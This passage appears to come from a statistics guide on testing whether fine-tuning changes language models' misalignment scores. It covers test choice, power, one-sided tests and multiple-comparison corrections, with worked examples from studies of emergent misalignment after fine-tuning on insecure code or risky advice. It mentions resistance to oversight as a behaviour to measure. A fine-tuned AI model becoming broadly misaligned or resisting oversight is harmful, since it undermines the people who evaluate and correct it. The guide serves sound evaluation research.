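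For continuous scores and ratings, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test because it is slightly more conservative on small sets, makes no parametric assumptions, and is already familiar to researchers in many fields. None of these reasons is strong here. The two tests' false positive rates on continuous scores differ by a tenth of a percentage point. When Arawjo resampled real benchmark results with continuous scores, the t-test had more power (72.9% compared with 69.6%).

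The simulations also could not reveal the Wilcoxon test's main weakness, its poor performance on skewed differences. In the cases without an effect, both sets of scores came from the same distribution, or Arawjo randomly swapped the scores within real pairs. Both methods make the differences symmetric. Urbano's simulations, in which the Wilcoxon test did so badly, used skewed differences with a mean of zero.

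Arawjo's reasoning about right-or-wrong answers also supports using the t-test for continuous scores. Arawjo preferred McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers partly because the Wilcoxon p-value disagreed with the confidence interval printed beside it about three times as often as McNemar's did. For continuous scores, the software prints a Wilcoxon p-value next to an interval for the mean difference, and these can disagree for the same kind of reason, whereas a t-test always agrees with its own interval.

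Arawjo says the software's minimum of 15 questions is only loosely based on the simulations, in which it was hardest to control false positives without losing power at about that size. Arawjo also cites evidence that corrections for judge bias work badly with very few human labels. Arawjo makes no guarantees below the minimum, but this doesn't show that a t-test fails with ten questions. With 15 questions and continuous scores, the ordinary paired t-interval contained the true mean difference 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.7% for the bootstrap interval. In the worst single setting, the t-interval's coverage fell to 86.7%, which is too low to be explained by chance.

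### "The sample is small, so use Wilcoxon"

Many researchers choose the Wilcoxon test because they have few observations. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, gave three language models 53 puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, then removed one example from each puzzle and asked again. They compared the scores with the Wilcoxon test because, with a "small" sample of 53, they could not assume that the differences were normally distributed. Gemini 3 Flash did significantly worse after the removal (p = 0.005), but the other two models did not (p = 0.42 and 0.56).

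A sample of 53 pairs is not small for a t-test, though the concern about normality is reasonable. By the rule of Boos and Hughes-Oliver, it is enough for a t-interval if the skewness of the differences is below about 1.3. The Wilcoxon test also has problems with small samples, and with five questions it cannot reach significance at all. It assumes that the distribution of the differences is symmetric rather than normal, and 53 differences cannot confirm either assumption.

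The researchers would have had a better reason to choose the Wilcoxon test if they had wanted to know whether the typical puzzle got harder. But they report average scores, which a t-test or sign-flip test would have matched more closely.

### Testing for normality first

Another common practice is to test the data for normality and use the result to choose between the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) compared two interfaces for writing instructions to a language model. Sixteen participants used both, so each pair of scores comes from one person rather than one question. The model's decisions matched the participants' own judgments better with the new interface. The average accuracy score was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the other interface, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data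 are normally distributed, gave a p-value of 0.33. Lee and Kahng took this as a sign that normality was not violated and ran a paired t-test, which gave a p-value of 0.024.

The t-test was a sensible choice, but the Shapiro-Wilk result adds little support for it. A p-value of 0.33 doesn't show that the data are normal, and the test often misses non-normality in small samples. If ten differences come from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the test detects the non-normality slightly less than half the time. With hundreds of questions, it detects departures from normality that are too small to affect the t-test at that sample size.

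Researchers also often test the wrong numbers for normality. For another outcome, Lee and Kahng report normality for each interface's results separately instead of testing the differences between them.

Using a normality test to decide whether to run a t-test can also make the t-test less reliable. William Schucany and Tony Ng simulated this in 2006 for the one-sample t-test, which is the calculation that a paired t-test performs on the differences. Keeping only the samples that passed the Shapiro-Wilk test did not correct the t-test's error rates, and for exponential data it made them worse. This is because a skewed population produces a normal-looking sample mainly when the sample happens to miss the long tail, and the t-test gives misleading results on such samples.

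If the data fail the normality test, the researcher usually switches to the Wilcoxon test. Whether the study measures the mean change or the typical change then depends on the data, when it should depend on why the researcher ran the evaluation.

The researcher's prior knowledge of the scores, such as whether most are near 0%, is a better guide. Schucany and Ng recommend plotting the data instead of running a formal test. A plot can reveal a mislabelled question or an extreme result that the report should describe, but it should not change which test is the main one.

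### How many questions

The number of questions for a paired t-test depends on d_z. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, a good approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 / d_z² + 1.92

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, the number of standard errors in Kaplan's minimum detectable drift. The added 1.92 corrects for having to estimate the standard deviation. Rounded up, the formula gives 199 questions for a d_z of 0.2, 34 for 0.5 and 15 for 0.8. The Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more questions if the differences are normally distributed.

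Few researchers know what d_z to expect, and Cohen's labels are a poor substitute. It is easier to start from the smallest change that would matter, in percentage points, and an estimate of how much the differences vary:

| Smallest mean change that matters | Questions if the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points | Questions if it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 199 | 787 |
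| 5 points | 34 | 128 |
| 10 points | 10 | 34 |

With ten questions, a t-test has 80% power only for a mean change as large as the standard deviation of the differences.

A null comparison before any fine-tuning shows how much random variation in the answers will add to this standard deviation. Researchers can estimate how much the effect of fine-tuning will vary between questions from an earlier fine-tune of a similar model, or else they have to guess.

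A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many questions are needed. If ten pilot differences are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the pilot estimate. The required number of questions depends on the square of the true standard deviation, so it could be half the calculated number or more than three times as many.

The pilot's mean difference is an even worse basis for planning, particularly if the researcher went ahead because the pilot looked promising. A t-test result is significant only if the observed d_z is large enough, and in a small study the minimum is high:

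| Questions | Smallest d_z that gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

Suppose the true d_z is 0.5. A study with ten questions has a 29% chance of a significant result, and every significant result will have a d_z of at least 0.72 in either direction. Anyone who reads only the significant studies will think the effect is at least 43% larger than it is. With 34 questions the minimum is 0.35, which is below the true value, so significant studies can underestimate the effect as well as overestimate it, and the exaggeration is much smaller.

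Lee and Kahng's published result was close to this limit. Their p-value of 0.024 with 16 pairs implies a d_z of about 0.63, and the smallest value that would have been significant was 0.53. The corresponding 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.02 to 0.24, so the true gain could be much smaller than the reported 0.13.

Some researchers calculate a study's power afterwards from the observed effect. This adds no information, because the result depends only on the p-value and the number of questions. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%.

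### A comparison of 24 and 320 questions

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* seems to give a real example of power growing with the number of questions. It used Wilcoxon tests to compare fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores with a reference model's, and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.01.

| Question set | Questions | Fine-tuned models | Share with a significant difference |
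|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the original work on emergent misalignment | 24 | 16 | 31% |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 7 | 100% |
| Everyday user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 60% |

The rise from 31% to 100% fits the theory, but the fall to 60% on the largest set does not. The three sets contain different kinds of questions, and the models differ too. The change may be larger on questions designed to provoke harmful answers than on everyday ones, regardless of how many questions there are.

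The 24 questions are also only eight distinct questions, each asked in plain, JSON and template formats. If the researchers had averaged over the formats, as with paraphrases, p could have fallen below 0.01 only if all eight had changed in the same direction.

The choice of reference model matters more than either of these. The paper compared each fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model, which had no instruction or safety training, although the fine-tuning started from the later, instruction-trained version. For one model, fine-tuned on insecure code, the paper gives scores for all three versions, so the same 24 answers can be compared with both references. Compared with the instruction-trained version, all 24 scores fell and the Wilcoxon p-value is far below 0.001, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. Compared with the pre-trained version, 13 scores rose and 11 fell, the average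 rose by 1.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.67, which is no evidence of a change.

Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the number of questions much better. The researchers trained one model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better than the other but gave less harmful answers. A large gap between two such runs might have pointed to a way of training that avoids broad misalignment. The table shows the largest gap in harmlessness for different numbers of questions drawn from the same 320.

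| Questions | Largest gap (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 2.1 |

With 24 questions, a researcher could have announced that one training schedule made the model almost 16 points safer, but the gap nearly disappeared when all 320 were used. Each question already had 100 sampled answers, so sampling more answers per question would not have prevented the mistake. Picking out the largest of many gaps exaggerates its size, just as looking only at significant results does.

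### One-sided tests

A researcher who only wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model worse can use a one-sided test. With ten questions, t has to reach 1.83 instead of 2.26, and the number of questions needed for 80% power at a d_z of 0.5 falls from 34 to 27. A one-sided Wilcoxon test can reach significance with five questions, because its smallest possible p-value with that many is 1/32, or 0.031.

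With a one-sided test for an increase in misalignment, a decrease can't count as a finding, however large it is. That is acceptable for a release check if the company would act only on an increase. It is poorly suited to research on what fine-tuning does, because training can also make a model safer, as some of Kaplan's runs on correct advice may have done.

The direction of a one-sided test has to be chosen before anyone sees the scores. A researcher who sees the scores first and then tests in whichever direction they moved has a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%. Readers usually cannot tell when the direction was chosen, so a two-sided test is the safer default, and a report that uses a one-sided test should also give the two-sided p-value.

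### Several fine-tunes or several behaviours

When a researcher tests four fine-tuned models against one base model, the Bonferroni correction amounts to multiplying every p-value by four. Holm's correction limits the risk of a false finding just as well and is never less powerful. It multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, then by two and by one. If a corrected value comes out smaller than the one before it, it takes the earlier value. For four fictional models:

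| Fine-tune | p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Three of the uncorrected p-values are below 0.05. Two remain significant with Holm's correction and one with Bonferroni's. Since Holm's correction needs no extra assumptions, there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni's for p-values.

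Majmudar and Filatova did not correct for testing three models, but their finding survives. Holm's correction raises Gemini's p-value from 0.005 to 0.016.

*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested ten versions of a question-answering system on 585 German questions about a fictional game world. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper compared the versions using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. Making the model reason in German instead of French raised the average rating from 3.49 to 3.70, with a corrected p-value of 0.019. German reasoning got the higher rating on 182 questions and French on 138, so the ratings were equal on the other 265, almost half. The paper reports these counts, which readers could not work out from the averages and the p-value.

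Comparisons that share a model tend to produce false findings together, so the risk of at least one is slightly smaller than it would be for separate experiments. The 19% rate of false findings in Mandujano Reyes's simulation would have been about 26% if the six tests had been independent. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%, slightly lower than necessary.

Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for sets of fewer than 30 questions. The procedure improves on Holm's correction when a researcher compares every model with every other, but gives the same result when the researcher compares each fine-tune only with the base model.

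Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions needed, and the plan should allow for this. With five fine-tunes, the strictest threshold is 0.01, and the number of questions needed for 80% power at a d_z of 0.5 rises from 34 to 51. Naming one comparison as the main one avoids this increase. For example, a study of five behaviours might name resistance to oversight as its main outcome, test it at the 5% level, and label the other four as exploratory.

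### Reporting the better of two p-values

Running both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test and reporting the smaller p-value is another form of multiple testing. The two tests usually agree, so this raises the false-positive rate only modestly when the differences are symmetric. In large samples, the rate rises from 5% to about 6% if the differences are normal and to about 7% if they follow the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution.

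The false-positive rate grows when a researcher chooses more than the test after seeing the scores. Also picking the direction of a one-sided test then brings the rate to about 12% with normal data. Deciding afterwards whether to drop an extreme question, how to treat zeros or which refusals to count as missing would raise it further.

When the differences are skewed, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test no longer test the same hypothesis. Someone who reports the smaller p-value as evidence of a change in the mean will wrongly claim a change at least as often as someone who always uses the Wilcoxon test, which did badly on such data in Urbano's simulations.

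Running both tests is fine, but the plan should name one as the main test, and the report should give the other's result whether or not the two agree.

### A procedure

A researcher can settle the following before sampling any answers from the fine-tuned model.

1. Decide what kind of change matters. A release decision usually depends on the mean change in percentage points, and a study of general disposition on the typical change. If rare, severe failures matter, set a limit for individual questions as well, such as a rise of 20 points, and plan to read the answers to any question that exceeds it.
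2. Set the smallest change that would matter, in percentage points. This figure also makes a non-significant result easier to interpret, because readers can check whether the confidence interval excludes it.
3. Estimate the standard deviation of the differences and calculate the number of questions. If the number is out of reach, work out what change the available questions could detect, and decide whether the study is still worth running.
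4. Choose the main test from the table below.
5. Choose a one-sided or two-sided test, list every comparison, and name either a main comparison or a correction.
6. Write down how to score refusals and unusable answers, and which questions count as one unit. Save the plan with a date.

| What the researcher expects | Main test |
|---|---|
| The mean matters, and most base scores are well away from 0% and 100% | Paired t-test with its confidence interval |
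| The mean matters, but most base scores are near 0% or a few large changes are likely | Sign-flip test, with the mean difference and every question's scores |
| The typical change matters, or the scores are ratings with comparable steps | Wilcoxon test with the Hodges-Lehmann estimate |
| Each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question | Exact McNemar's test |
| Fewer than six questions are likely to change | None of the nonparametric tests can reach two-sided significance, so add questions or report the scores without a test |

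If the differences are strongly skewed, no test on ten questions, including the sign-flip test in the second row, can reliably show that the mean rose. The only real remedy is a larger and more varied set of questions.

### A sample report

In the ten-question example, the base scores run from 4% to 76%, so the table points to the paired t-test. Suppose the researcher planned for a standard deviation of 6 points, about what random variation in the answers would produce. The report could then read:

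> The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 45.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the base model (10 questions, 100 completions per question from each model). The mean paired difference was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 7.7 (paired t-test, t = 5.74 with 9 degrees of freedom, two-sided p = 0.0003). The rate rose on all ten questions, by 1 to 10 points. The analysis plan, written before sampling, named the t-test as the main test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as a check. The Wilcoxon test gave an exact two-sided p of 0.002. The standardised difference was d_av = 0.23, and the two models' rates correlated at 0.99 across questions. The plan assumed differences with a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives ten questions 80% power to detect a mean change of about 6 points. There was one training run and one comparison, and no completions were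 missing. The appendix lists the questions and both models' rates.

The paragraph starts with the two averages and their difference in percentage points, because readers can judge those without any statistics. It ends with a pointer to the full scores, so that anyone can check the calculations.

In a real report, the researcher would also have to comment on the standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is half what the plan assumed from sampling noise alone. The low value could be due to chance, or the completions may not have been independent, for instance because a caching error returned the same answers more than once.
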